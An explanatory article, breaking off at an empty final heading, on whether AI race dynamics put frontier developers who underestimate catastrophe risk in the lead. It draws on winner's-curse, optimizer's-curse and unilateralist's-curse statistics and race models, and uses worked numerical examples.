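# Winner's curse selection in AI development: whether developers who underestimate catastrophe risk end up in the lead

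## The argument and the terms it uses

Winner's curse selection in AI development is the hypothesis that competition among frontier developers tends to put those who underestimate catastrophe risk in the lead. Frontier developers are the companies or state projects whose AI systems are among the most capable at a given time. Catastrophe risk is the probability that developing or deploying an AI system causes very large, widely shared and irreversible harm. Nobody has a reliable way to measure that probability, so each developer relies on its own judgment, called its risk estimate. The estimation error is the gap between this estimate and the true risk. An estimate that is too low is called optimistic.

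The idea comes from the study of auctions, where the highest bidder for something of uncertain value is often the one who overestimated it. In AI, the mistake would be underestimating a danger, and most of the people harmed would not have been among the competing developers.

### Five premises

The argument runs as follows.

1. Developers face a largely shared catastrophe risk. A given kind of AI system is about equally dangerous whoever builds it, and a catastrophe would hurt nearly everyone.
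2. Each developer estimates that risk with error.
3. A developer with a lower estimate invests more and deploys earlier.
4. Investment and speed bring a developer to the frontier.
5. What the leading developers do largely decides whether the catastrophe happens.

If the first four premises hold, the race sorts developers by the errors in their estimates of the risk. Those who guessed too high spend less, wait longer and fall behind, or never enter, which leaves those who guessed too low in front. The leader's underestimate is the average amount by which this sorting puts the leading developer's estimate below the true risk. Given the fifth premise, it matters because the decisions with the largest consequences rest with people whose judgment of the danger is worse than the average developer's.

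An invented example makes this concrete. Let the true risk be 10%, and let five developers estimate it at 4%, 7%, 10%, 13% and 16%. Their average is exactly right. Suppose also that all five want the same outcome and agree that the system is worth building only if the risk is below 5%. If they knew the truth, none of them would build it. As things stand, four hold back and the developer at 4% goes ahead, with an estimate six percentage points too low. With fresh evidence a different developer might arrive at the low number, but whoever did so would lead. An observer who surveyed all five would find a well-informed industry, and would learn very little about the one developer that builds. (The 5% cut-off only keeps the arithmetic short. If all five build, and each spends more the safer it thinks the system is, the lead still goes to the developer at 4%.)

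The argument does not require bias or bad faith. The five developers in the example may all have studied the evidence honestly and with equal skill, and their errors cancel out. The harm comes from the race, which selects one of the five estimates non-randomly.

### From oil leases to shared dangers

Thaler (1988) credits the idea of the winner's curse to three engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield, Capen, Clapp and Campbell, who published on it in 1971. According to AAPG Explorer's *Bid Winners Can Face 'Curse'*, the company had once won everything it bid for at a lease sale, which strained its budget for a couple of years, and the three had the job of preventing a repeat. When oil companies bid for the right to drill a tract, the oil underneath is worth roughly the same to all of them, but each has to estimate how much there is. The company with the highest estimate tends to bid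 most and win. *On Competitive Bidding* quotes the engineers' point that a company's estimates can be right on average across all the tracts it bids on and still be too high for the tracts it wins, and supports it with a formal model. The remedy is shading, which means that a bidder corrects its estimate for the fact that it wins only when it is the most optimistic.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, extended the reasoning from purchases to actions that affect everybody. When any one of several well-meaning actors can take an action alone, the action tends to happen too often, and they call this the unilateralist's curse. In one of their hypothetical cases, each of twenty nations can cool the Earth by releasing sulphate aerosols. Nineteen decide against it, but the twentieth judges the benefits larger than the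 costs and goes ahead, lowering the temperature for all twenty. Bostrom and colleagues stress that the curse arises among agents who care only about the common good, and that their model assumes random errors with no bias in either direction. Adding agents makes the curse worse, because the highest of many estimates lies further above the truth than the highest of a few.

The AI argument combines the winner's curse and the unilateralist's curse. Developers compete, as bidders do in the auction, and the most optimistic one outspends the others, but the loss falls on outsiders, as in the aerosol example. An oil company that overpays for leases loses its own money, can see the loss in its accounts, and can bid more carefully next time, whereas a developer has no chance to be more careful after an irreversible catastrophe. The related optimizer's curse can operate within a single developer. The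 option that looks best among several tends to turn out worse than estimated, and this applies to safety plans too.

### Three traits that look alike

A developer may race ahead with a dangerous system for any of three reasons, and observers cannot tell which from its conduct alone.

It may have a low risk estimate. It may have a high risk tolerance, which is how much catastrophe risk it accepts for a given gain, whatever its estimate. Or it may stand to collect a private gain while the loss falls mostly on others. Suppose, to continue with invented numbers, that a catastrophe would be nineteen times as bad as success would be good. Someone who weighs the two evenly should then build only if the risk is below one in twenty, or 5%. With the true risk at 10%, here are three developers that all build:

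- One believes the risk is 4%.
- Another knows that it is 10%, agrees about the size of the loss, and is willing to run risks of up to 15% for a prize like this.
- The last also knows that it is 10%, and is no fonder of gambling than anyone else, but it counts only what reaches its own books. On those books a catastrophe is four times as bad as success is good, so building pays at any risk below 20%.

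If all three developers then saw convincing evidence that the risk is 10%, the first would stop, because it was making a mistake by its own standards. The other two would learn nothing new and would carry on.

"Least risk-averse" is the wrong term for the developer that gets ahead, because it describes one that knows the odds and has a high tolerance for risk. The selection argument is about developers that sincerely believe the odds are good. Information can correct a mistaken estimate, and the developer has reason to welcome the correction, but information cannot correct a preference. If the problem lies in the estimates, then shading might solve much of it, as might a pooling rule, which combines several parties' estimates into one that they all act on. A developer that likes the gamble, or that would not bear the losses, needs a different remedy, such as a legal limit or a financial charge.

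*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which developers can have reason to deploy dangerous AI even if they judge the risk correctly. The players are rational, a catastrophe would hit all of them, and the winner takes nearly the whole prize. Under these assumptions, the size of the catastrophe risk does not affect whether a player waits or deploys, so better estimates would change nothing. Raising the risk even enlarges what the paper calls the "suicide region", the set of conditions in which players deploy although the risk-adjusted expected outcome is negative. Liability that makes unsafe deployment costly to the developer itself does help in the model, as do windfall clauses, which are commitments to share out the winner's prize. The result is theoretical and depends heavily on how little is left for those who come second, but it is a reason to expect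 less from correcting estimates.

In practice the traits mix, because a company with a fortune at stake will find reassuring evidence easier to believe, so private gain can lead to a low estimate. If a developer already knows its rivals' higher estimates and still holds to 4%, more reports may not correct its estimation error. Deference rules are meant for such cases. Under these rules, a party acts on others' judgment, whatever it believes itself.

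### Who has made the argument for AI

For AI the argument exists mostly in pieces, and different authors hold different ones.

The part of the argument about error is the easiest to attribute. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*, a short reply to Bostrom and colleagues, starts from the winner's curse at auctions and asks where the unilateralist's curse does real damage, given that institutions keep it in check in many fields. He names tail risks (small probabilities of extreme harm), under-regulated areas and new technologies, and he thinks future AI, which he distinguishes from the AI of 2016, is all three. He expects large errors in estimates of tail risks because, with little data, conclusions depend on the choice of model, so different actors arrive at very different views. He therefore argues that a large technology company, which can roll out an innovation to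 huge numbers of people at once, should not rely on its "own naïve initial judgement". Armstrong takes the company's size and power to act as given, and does not ask whether optimism helped anyone to acquire them.

In an aside on voting, Bostrom and colleagues consider letting everyone capable of an action vote on whether it should go ahead. They point out that some parties are incapable only because they once judged the action a bad idea and stopped developing the means for it, so the vote is biased towards those in favour. Applied to AI developers, this is very nearly the claim that those with low risk estimates end up in the lead. But the passage is about how to design a fair vote, and Bostrom and colleagues do not develop it into a theory of who leads.

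The fullest statement of the argument is in Carlsmith (2022), *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a long report on whether AI systems might seek power in ways their makers never intended. Carlsmith separates what decision-makers believe about a system's safety from the costs and benefits they consider when deciding whether to deploy it. This matches the distinction between an estimate and the other two traits. He then argues that as more actors become able to build such systems, it becomes more likely that some will lack caution. Some may be overconfident about their systems' safety, while others may tolerate more risk or care more about profit than harm to society. In a footnote to this list, he suggests an analogy with the winner's curse in one sentence but doesn't develop it. He also argues that effort spent on safety competes with effort spent on capability, so developers that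 skimp on safety may scale up faster. Unless the others also cut back on safety, the developers he calls "least cautious", who also care least about harm to society, could gradually come to control the strongest systems.

That covers nearly every step from a developer's judgment of the risk to its place at the frontier to the outcome, but it differs from the selection argument in two ways. Carlsmith's "least cautious" covers all three traits together, so he does not say how much of the problem would remain if every developer were well informed. His developers also get ahead by spending less on safety, whereas in the selection argument they get ahead by investing more because they think the risk is lower. Both could happen in the same company. Carlsmith also gives reasons to doubt that competition will favor the least cautious. Social responsibility may go along with talent and access to resources,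 in which case more careful developers might lead. Drug companies also compete to be first, and regulation and liability seem to have kept them from a race to the bottom on safety.

*Won't the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, on the site If Anyone Builds It, part of the online supplement to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, answers its title with "Not in general." It cites Volkswagen, which cheated on emissions tests from 2008 to 2015, and Boeing, whose 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people. Both remain among the largest companies in their industries. Carlsmith, by contrast, uses the same crashes to show how expensive safety failures can be, since they cost Boeing about $20 billion directly and tens of billions more in cancelled orders. Both readings can be right, because a company can lose billions and stay large, but two hand-picked survivors cannot show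 that cutting corners helps in general. The supplement also doesn't describe an honest misjudgment in either case. Volkswagen cheated, and Boeing's management, by the supplement's account, knew of the flaw and played it down.

*Racing to the Precipice*, a model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman that *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates, contains the purest form of the premise that the leader's conduct decides the outcome. The firm with the highest score develops the decisive AI system first, and that firm's level of safety alone sets the chance of disaster. Firms differ in capability but share one level of enmity, which measures how bad they consider a rival's victory compared with a disaster. The higher the enmity, the more safety they will give up to win. But each firm knows how its chosen level of safety affects the chance of disaster, so the model describes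 private incentives and leaves out estimation error.

Karnofsky (2022), in *Racing through a minefield*, distinguishes cautious developers, who take very seriously the risk that AI systems pursue aims of their own, from incautious ones. He expects the incautious to end up with the more powerful systems if the cautious refrain from building, which largely matches the selection argument. But he concludes that cautious developers may need to stay near the front themselves, moving fast enough that others' systems cannot overpower them and slowly enough to avoid causing the disaster. A developer that accepts this advice can hold a high risk estimate and still invest heavily. This weakens the link between a low estimate and a fast pace, and makes a place at the frontier weaker evidence of what a developer believes. Karnofsky also notes that well-meaning developers can easily slip into thinking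 that their own systems are safer than everyone else's and that they should therefore go first.

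## Theory: what selecting the most optimistic estimate does

The winner's curse, the optimizer's curse and the unilateralist's curse all follow from the same statistical fact. When several people estimate the same quantity and their errors average zero, the largest error is still above zero on average. We can use this to estimate roughly how much the leading developer underestimates catastrophe risk, and to work out what makes that underestimate larger or smaller.

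### The largest of several errors

Suppose two people independently estimate the value of the same object, and each estimate is equally likely to be one unit too high or one unit too low. Each estimate is right on average. Both are too low only a quarter of the time, so the higher of the two is too high three-quarters of the time, and on average it is half a unit too high. With five people, the highest estimate is too low only if all five are too low, which has a 1 in 32 chance of happening.

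Real errors vary in size. The usual assumption is that they follow a bell curve (the normal distribution), whose standard deviation measures how large a typical error is. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that choosing the highest estimate can then lead to substantial disappointment. Their figures for up to ten estimates, which Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*, reproduces, include these:

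| Number of estimates | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the largest error, in standard deviations | 0 | 0.56 | 0.85 | 1.03 | 1.16 | 1.54 |

With 30 estimates, the average is about two standard deviations, according to a textbook passage quoted in the blog post *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It*.

The formula behind the table uses F(x), the chance that a single error is smaller than x. If the errors are independent, the chance that all N of them are smaller than x is F(x)^N. This chance shrinks as N grows, so the group becomes more likely to contain a large error.

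Ben-Haim proves the result in two steps, without assuming a bell curve or independence. The option that looks best has an estimate at least as high as that of the option that really is best, and a true value no higher, so its error must be at least as large. The error of the truly best option averages zero, because its estimate played no part in picking it out. The error of the option that looks best therefore averages zero or more.

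The table gives the largest error in standard deviations, so doubling the typical error doubles the largest one. Doubling the number of estimates from five to ten raises it by only a third. For AI, this means how badly developers misjudge the risk matters more than how many developers there are. Bell-curve errors are symmetric, so the lowest of five risk estimates is, on average, as far below the truth as the highest is above it.

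### Who selects and who pays

The three curses differ in who does the selecting and who suffers from it.

| | Who selects | Which estimates compete | Who bears the loss | Resemblance to developers competing for the lead | Difference from them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winner's curse | The auction, which goes to the highest bidder | One from each bidder, all about the same item | The winning bidder | Rivals compete, and the most optimistic tends to win | The loss stays with the winner, who can bid lower next time |
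| Optimizer's curse | A single decision-maker | Its own, one for each option | The decision-maker | Each developer chooses among safety plans in this way | There are no rivals |
| Unilateralist's curse | Nobody, since any one actor can go ahead | One from each actor, all about the same action | Everyone the action affects | One optimist can decide for everybody | The actors share one aim and gain nothing by being first |

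In the unilateralist's curse, sometimes nobody acts, because even the most optimistic actor may think the action is a bad idea. But an auction nearly always has a winner, and a race always has a leader, so competition can put an optimist in the lead even in a year when no developer does anything dangerous. Whether the leader's error then causes harm depends on how high the true risk is.

### One chooser with several options

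*The optimizer's curse* (2026), a note on a statistics blog, traces the term to Smith and Winkler's paper. In their simplest example, an analyst compares three options that are all worth zero and estimates each with a standard deviation of one. The highest estimate averages 0.85. Smith and Winkler call the gap between this average and the true value of zero the expected disappointment.

Equal options are the worst case. If one option is clearly better than the others, it will usually also look best, and then the choice owes less to lucky errors. Smith and Winkler calculated how quickly this reduces the disappointment, but their simulation contained a mistake. For three options spaced one standard deviation apart, the 2006 paper gave an expected disappointment of 0.22. After a reader at a consulting firm noticed the problem, Smith and Winkler (2007) issued a correction, which puts the figure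 at 0.54. At that spacing the analyst picks the best option 73% of the time. Even with options two standard deviations apart the disappointment is 0.21, where the original had 0.05. The curse therefore survives fairly large differences between the options. (The old numbers are still in circulation, and Ben-Haim's notes of 2019 reprint them.)

An analyst can be disappointed by her choice without being harmed by it. In the example with three worthless options, she is no worse off picking one than another. She loses something only if she could have turned down all three, or if she spends money because she believes her pick is worth 0.85.

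Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each estimate as a noisy measurement and use Bayes' rule to combine it with what one would have expected beforehand. This lowers high estimates, and lowers the noisiest ones most. If all the estimates are equally noisy and the analyst expected the same of every option, the analyst expects less but the ranking doesn't change. If some are noisier than others, the correction can change the choice. A reader's comment under *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It* illustrates this with ten boxes of gold coins. One box has a reliable label of 50. The other nine hold 45 coins each but have unreliable labels between 36 and 60, so the box labeled 60 looks best but holds fewer coins than the one labeled 50. A developer comparing a well-understood safety method with several untried ones faces a similar problem.

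A practical weakness of the remedy is that it needs probability distributions, and Ben-Haim asks where they come from. An oil company can use records of past wells to learn how large its errors usually are, but nobody has a comparable record of AI catastrophes.

The optimizer's curse can also make the race between developers worse. Suppose five developers each compare three equally good safety plans and adopt the one that looks best. The average developer is then too optimistic before any race begins. The leader has the lowest of fifteen risk estimates instead of the lowest of five. If all the errors are independent, its average underestimate rises from 1.16 to about 1.74 standard deviations. A developer probably makes similar mistakes about all its own plans, so the true increase would be smaller.

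### Several actors and one action

In the basic model of the unilateralist's curse, V* stands for the true value of an action to everybody, counting both its benefits and its harms. Each of N actors sees V* plus an independent error, and acts if the total is above zero. When V* is negative, an actor correctly holds back as long as its error is smaller than −V*, which has probability F(−V*). All N actors hold back with probability F(−V*)^N. The chance that at least one of them goes ahead is therefore

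1 − F(−V*)^N.

If V* = −1, the action does harm equal to one standard deviation of the actors' errors, and a single actor would go ahead 16% of the time. The chance that at least one actor goes ahead is about 50% with four actors and 58% with five. With twenty, the number of nations in the aerosol example, it is 97%.

The working-paper version of *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) includes a proof that the chance of at least one actor wrongly going ahead approaches certainty as the number of actors grows. The only exception is when errors have a maximum size and the action is so bad that even the largest error could not make it look good. A general tendency to pessimism makes each actor less likely to go ahead wrongly, which may offset the effect for a moderate number of actors, but the chance still rises with every actor added.

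Adding more actors would help if everyone averaged their estimates. Bostrom and colleagues contrast their result with Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result about voting. They read the theorem as showing that the average judgment of a reasonably competent group moves closer to the truth as the group grows. But the highest estimate triggers the action, and it moves further from the truth as the group grows.

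The clearest real case in their paper is the introduction of wild rabbits to Australia. Many people in the mid-nineteenth century could have done this. In 1859 the landowner Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two from England, reportedly saying that a few could do little harm. They multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland. Austin seems to have made an honest misjudgment, but one anecdote can't show how many others considered the idea and rejected it.

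Because V* includes benefits, the actor that goes ahead may have judged the harm correctly and overestimated the benefit, and the same could be true of an AI developer. If developers' estimates of AI's benefits vary as much as their estimates of its risks, the leader is likely to overestimate the benefits and underestimate the risks, and its error about catastrophe risk alone will be smaller than these formulas suggest.

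### An example with a true risk of 10%

A bell curve does not suit percentages very well. Around a risk of 10%, it would allow estimates below zero and treat the step from 2% to 1% as equal to the step from 50% to 49%. Log-odds avoid both problems. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so a risk of 10% has odds of 1 to 9. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio, here −2.20. An error of one unit on this scale multiplies or divides the odds by about 2.7.

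In this invented example, the true risk is 10%, and each developer's error in log-odds has an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1. About two-thirds of developers will give estimates between 4% and 23%. With five developers, the lowest estimate is on average 1.16 log-odds units too low. The true risk is −2.20 in log-odds, so subtracting 1.16 gives −3.36, which corresponds to odds of about 1 to 29, or a risk of 3.4%. With ten developers, the lowest estimate is about 2.3%.

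So the leader of the five believes that the danger is roughly a third of what it really is. The number depends heavily on the size of the errors. If the standard deviation were 0.5, the lowest of five would be just under 6%, and if it were 2, the lowest would be about 1%. (These are averages on the log-odds scale. Averaging the percentages themselves would give about 4% in the main example.)

The calculation also assumes that the developer with the lowest estimate always leads. If money, talent or luck also help decide the race, the leader will often be another developer, and the leader's average underestimate will be smaller. The assumptions about errors also need weakening, because developers may make the same mistakes and some may really be safer than others.

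### Errors that developers share

Errors in different estimates are often correlated. Smith and Winkler, in a passage that Ben-Haim quotes, give the example of a company comparing several ways to develop an oil field. If the company has overestimated the amount of oil, every plan will look too good. AI developers probably share errors too, since they can read the same research and test similar systems.

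Each developer's error can be split into a part shared by all developers and a private part. The shared part moves every estimate by the same amount, so only the private part affects which developer's estimate is lowest. If the shared part accounts for half the variance (the standard deviation squared), the private errors have a standard deviation of about 0.71. The lowest of five estimates is then on average 0.82 units too low, instead of 1.16. In the example with a true risk of 10%, the leader's estimate rises from 3.4% to about 4.7%.

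The shared error still affects every estimate. If it makes them all 0.71 units too low, which is an ordinary amount for an error of this size, a typical developer puts the risk at about 5% and the leader puts it at about 2.4%. Both are too low, but comparing them would reveal only the difference between them. If the shared error instead makes every estimate too high by the same amount, a typical developer puts the risk at about 18%. The leader, whose estimate is the lowest of the five, puts it at about 9%, which is close to the truth.

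Shared errors also lower the chance that somebody takes a harmful action. In the model of the unilateralist's curse with five actors and V* = −1, that chance is 58% if the errors are independent, about 41% if half the variance is shared, and 16% if the errors are identical, because the five actors then behave like one. But when actors with identical errors do make the mistake, none of them objects. Agreement among developers is therefore weak evidence of safety if they all learned about the risk in the same way.

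### When some developers really are safer

The true risk may differ between developers, though we have so far assumed that it is the same for all of them. A company with better security or a better understanding of its systems would have good reason for a lower estimate.

Suppose that the developers' true risks, in log-odds, vary around a common average with standard deviation t, and that each developer estimates its own risk with an error of standard deviation s. The estimates then vary for both reasons, with a standard deviation of √(s² + t²). Write m for the average of the largest error from the first table, which is 1.16 for five developers. The lowest estimate lies m·√(s² + t²) below the common average. If both quantities follow a bell curve, a fraction s²/(s² + t²) of that distance is error, on average, and the rest is real safety. Multiplying the two gives the leader's underestimate:

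m·s²/√(s² + t²).

If there are no real differences, t is zero and the formula reduces to m·s, as in the example above. The table shows the results for five developers, with s = 1 and an average true risk of 10%.

| Real differences between developers (t) | Leader's estimate of its own risk | Leader's true risk | Leader's underestimate, in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.4% | 10% | 1.16 |
| 0.5 | 2.9% | 7.9% | 1.04 |
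| 1 | 2.1% | 4.7% | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.8% | 1.4% | 0.52 |

When the real differences are as large as the errors (t = 1), the leader's true risk is 4.7%, more than twice its estimate of 2.1%. Half of its apparent advantage is real, and it is still safer than a developer picked at random, whose risk would typically be 10%. This matches Smith and Winkler's corrected figures, in which real differences between the options weaken the curse without quickly removing it.

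A developer that knew both s and t could correct its own estimate. With t = 1, it should move its estimate halfway to the average, which turns 2.1% into 4.7%. This applies Smith and Winkler's Bayesian remedy to developers. But good safety work and chance error can both lower the estimate, and a developer cannot tell from the estimate alone how much each contributed. Every developer with a low estimate can attribute it to better methods, and some will be right.

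The size of t depends on the kind of danger. If the main threat is theft of a system, the risk could differ greatly between companies because of their security practices. If the threat comes from a property of the technology that nobody yet understands, the companies are likely to face much the same risk, and the first row of the table describes their situation better.

### When the error does harm

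The winner's curse does harm only when a correct estimate would have led the developer not to build. Suppose building is worthwhile at any risk below 20%. A developer that believes the risk is 3.4% when it is 10% has made a large error, but building is still the right decision.

The next table shows how much harm this does, using the earlier assumption that building is worthwhile only below a risk of 5%, with success counted as +1 and catastrophe as −19. Five developers are assumed to share this view of the stakes, have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1 in log-odds, and build if their own estimate is below 5%. One system is assumed to be enough to bring about the benefit or the catastrophe.

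| True risk | Value of building | Chance that a lone developer builds | Chance that at least one of five builds | Average result with five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | +0.6 | 83% | over 99% | +0.60 |
| 6% | −0.2 | 42% | 94% | −0.19 |
| 10% | −1 | 23% | 72% | −0.72 |
| 15% | −2 | 11% | 45% | −0.90 |
| 20% | −3 | 6% | 26% | −0.79 |
| 30% | −5 | 2% | 9% | −0.43 |
| 50% | −9 | under 1% | about 1% | −0.07 |

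The expected damage is greatest when the true risk is around 15%, which is three times the acceptable level but which one developer in nine would still miss. At a true risk of 6%, at least one of the five developers almost always builds when it shouldn't, but the expected harm is small because building is only slightly worse than not building. At 50%, the mistake would be far more harmful, but even the most optimistic of the five can usually see the danger.

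Obviously dangerous systems are unlikely to be built only if the errors are moderate. When errors are large, the winner's curse does the most harm with the most dangerous systems. With a standard deviation of 2, the chance that at least one of the five builds at a true risk of 50% rises from about 1% to 31%, and the average result at that risk falls to −2.8, worse than anything in the table.

The row for 2% shows the opposite effect. Building is worthwhile at that risk, but a lone developer would wrongly refuse 17% of the time. With five developers, at least one nearly always builds, and society gets the benefit.

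### If building AI is worth the risk

The last row is the basis of a serious objection. Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge that their model shows no problem when the true value of an action is positive, because a few overcautious actors can't stop the others from acting. If advanced AI is worth its risks, selecting the most optimistic developers may only ensure that somebody builds it.

A commenter raised the objection in a discussion of the forum post *What if we just didn't build AGI*. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people at most kinds of intellectual work.) The post describes a coordination problem in which everyone might privately think the race is reckless, but nobody wants to be the one to slow down. The commenter answered that AI's benefits, such as higher incomes and earlier medical advances, would be widely shared too. On this view, AI developers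 expect less danger than critics do or care more about the benefits, which is an ordinary disagreement rather than a winner's curse.

The same commenter warned that the winner's curse can also work in reverse. If any one of several regulators can block a project, the most pessimistic one decides, and good projects will be blocked too often. Bostrom and colleagues agree that this is the same problem in reverse, and give the example of the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution.

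The objection is correct that the statistics of the largest error cannot show whether AI's true value is positive or negative. But selection still occurs even if the dispute is a normal disagreement. Developers who disagree about a shared risk cannot all be right, and a race that favors low estimates does so whether or not those estimates are accurate.

Another commenter replied that the choice is rarely between building AI now and never building it. Many people who put the chance of disaster at 10% or more would still oppose a permanent ban. But the commenter expected that, without rivals, most company leaders who think they may succeed in building AGI would want to spend a year or two on safety testing as they got close. On this view, V* should stand for the value of a particular decision, such as releasing a given system this month with its current safeguards. That value can be negative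 even if AI as a whole is a great benefit.

The leader's error could matter in a project that everyone is right to pursue. Suppose, for illustration, that a catastrophe is only four times as bad as success is good, so building is worthwhile at any risk below 20%. The true risk is 10% today, and a year of testing would cut it to 4%. If success is worth 1, building now is worth 0.5 on average, and building after a year is worth 0.8, minus the loss from delay. If that loss is 0.15, waiting is better. But a leader that estimates today's risk at 3.4%, and expects testing to reduce it by the same proportion, sees a benefit from waiting of only 0.1, so it builds immediately.

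The commenter who raised the objection doubted that the best pace for society is much slower than the present one. In the example, this would mean that delay causes a large loss or that testing achieves little. If the loss from delay were more than 0.3, building at once would be the right choice even given the true risk, and the leader's error would do no harm. If the loss were less than 0.1, even the optimistic leader would wait.

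## Theory: when a low risk estimate puts a developer ahead

The lowest of five risk estimates describes the leader only if the most optimistic developer leads. Formal models of AI races can show when this would happen, but in most of them the players agree about how dangerous the technology is and differ in skill or in how much they want to win. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), for example, models two countries that consider a moratorium on superintelligence. It treats the harm from a misaligned system as an objective fact and leaves differing beliefs to future work. To test the selection argument, we have to add differing beliefs to these models and see who gets ahead.

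Whether a low risk estimate puts a developer ahead depends largely on how a more worried rival responds when that developer speeds up. If the rival matches its pace, neither takes the lead, but if the rival stays slower, the less worried developer leads.

### Skill and risk-taking in one score

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between n teams to build the first AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins the race. Its AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team receives 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − e if a rival's does, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e is the enmity between teams.

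Cutting safety raises a team's score, but the most capable team still wins in equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own choice. If the teams know nobody's capability, not even their own, they all pick the same safety level, so the most capable team wins. If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses a safety level of c/(en − e + 1), or complete safety if that number is above 1. Here c is the team's capability, n is the number of teams, and e is how much each team minds a rival winning, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as much as a catastrophe). More capable teams therefore take more precautions, while the least capable take the biggest risks and lose. If all capabilities are public, the top team wins again, and its safety level equals its lead in capability over the second team divided by e (or 1, if that is lower).

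The race can still be very dangerous when no team misjudges the risk. If two teams think a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster (e = 1) and μ = 2, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give a chance of disaster of zero when nobody knows any capabilities, 33% when each team knows its own, and 42% when all capabilities are public. With five teams, the figures are 60%, 67% and 67%.

The most capable team always wins because even the smallest advantage in score decides the race. Emery, Park and Trager (2022), in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a preliminary draft, add luck to the model. Players who are behind cut more corners, and the more luck matters, the more often they win. The leader may then be a risk-taker, but it took risks because it was behind and not because it thought the danger was small. (Participants in the laboratory race of *Falling Behind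 Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) often chose unsafe development too, even at the highest private risk.)

Suppose that one team in the original model wrongly believes it can lower its safety level by 0.1 without adding any danger. Its score rises by 0.1, which makes up for the largest possible difference in skill if μ is 0.1, but only one hundredth of that difference if μ is 10. Optimism can therefore determine which team wins when their skills are nearly equal, but it matters little when skill varies widely.

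### When everyone matches the most reckless player

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, only the winner can cause a disaster. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, assumes that every player brings a version of the technology to market and that any of them can cause a catastrophe. Each of N players chooses x, which measures how loosely it restricts its technology. At some unknown level, looseness triggers a catastrophe, and F(x) is the chance that this level is x or lower. The danger therefore depends only on the least restrained player. A catastrophe costs every player 1. If there is none, the players compete for a prize, and player i wins with probability

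x_i^a / (x_1^a + … + x_N^a).

The exponent a measures how decisive a technological advantage is. When a is close to zero, all players have about the same chance of winning, and when it is very large, the least restrained player is almost certain to win. The prize is worth v, which can differ between players.

Polborn shows that in any pure-strategy equilibrium, meaning one in which nobody chooses at random, all players pick the same x. The player with the loosest limits alone determines the risk of catastrophe, so a player with tighter limits will relax them until it catches up, since this improves its chance of winning without raising that risk. The player with the highest v, whom Polborn calls the most reckless, has the most to gain from going beyond the common level, so its preferences alone set that level. But because everyone matches it, each player, including the most reckless, wins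 with probability 1/N.

Complete recklessness is always an equilibrium, since a player that tightens its limits alone becomes less likely to win and makes nobody safer. A more restrained equilibrium is possible only if the most reckless player doesn't want to go further. For this, Polborn derives the necessary condition

[(N − 1)/N²] × [v/(1 + v/N)] × a ≤ ε.

The left side reflects how much a player gains from loosening its limits slightly. On the right, ε is the survival elasticity, the percentage by which the chance of avoiding a catastrophe falls when the limits loosen by 1%. If a is large enough, no restrained level meets the condition, and all players give up restraint even when the prize is tiny compared with the catastrophe.

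Polborn works through a case in which the catastrophe level is equally likely to lie anywhere in a range and the benefit of winning is a tenth of the harm from a catastrophe (v = 0.1). With two developers, his formula gives a catastrophe risk in the safest equilibrium of 6.7% when a = 3 and 42% when a = 30. A single developer would take no risk, because it has nobody to beat.

Polborn's players all agree on F, but the physicists in his opening example disagreed. Some physicists on the Manhattan Project feared that an atomic explosion would set off a chain reaction in the atmosphere. Hans Bethe was convinced that it wouldn't, and others were less sure. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, said he would stop if the chance was more than about three in a million, and the calculated figure came out slightly lower. Polborn dismisses such precision as fantasy, because the risk depended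 on whether the physicists had chosen the right model. He notes that an early hydrogen bomb released two and a half times the energy its designers had calculated. He suggests that 1% may have been a more realistic estimate.

We can extend Polborn's model by giving each player its own F and the same v. Unless it thinks a catastrophe is certain, a player with tighter limits than its rivals still gains by relaxing them to match, because doing so doesn't add to the risk. The player that sees the lowest survival elasticity is now most tempted to go further, so the most optimistic player replaces Polborn's most reckless player and sets the level for everyone. A developer that puts the risk at 30% ends up with the same limits as one that puts it at 3%.

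A developer who underestimates the risk is no more likely than the others to win, so the leader's underestimate is zero on average. Yet the danger is as high as it would be if every developer shared that low estimate. Comparing the leader's beliefs with its rivals' would show no selection effect, even though one developer's mistake set the risk for everyone.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a race over time, and extending the model in a similar way leads to the same result. Two firms choose at each moment how fast to develop, from a complete pause to full speed. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate g, a fraction of full speed. When the leading firm's capabilities exceed safety knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. If the risk is low, racing is the only equilibrium. If it is high, the only equilibrium is for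 the firms to pace themselves. At intermediate risk, both equilibria are possible.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that profits grow by 20% a year when both firms develop at full speed, and that safety advances half as fast as development. If both firms slow to the pace of safety, their annual profit growth falls by 10 percentage points. In Fudenberg and Koh's formula, slowing down together is better for both firms than racing if the effective hazard, a summary of the yearly risk from racing, is at least 10%. If one firm believes the hazard is 4% and the other believes it is 12%, the first wants to race and the second would rather that both slowed down. But the second can't lower the danger by slowing down alone, because the danger depends on whichever firm is ahead. Since development has no direct cost in this model, the second firm's best response is to race as well.

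### When worried developers hang back

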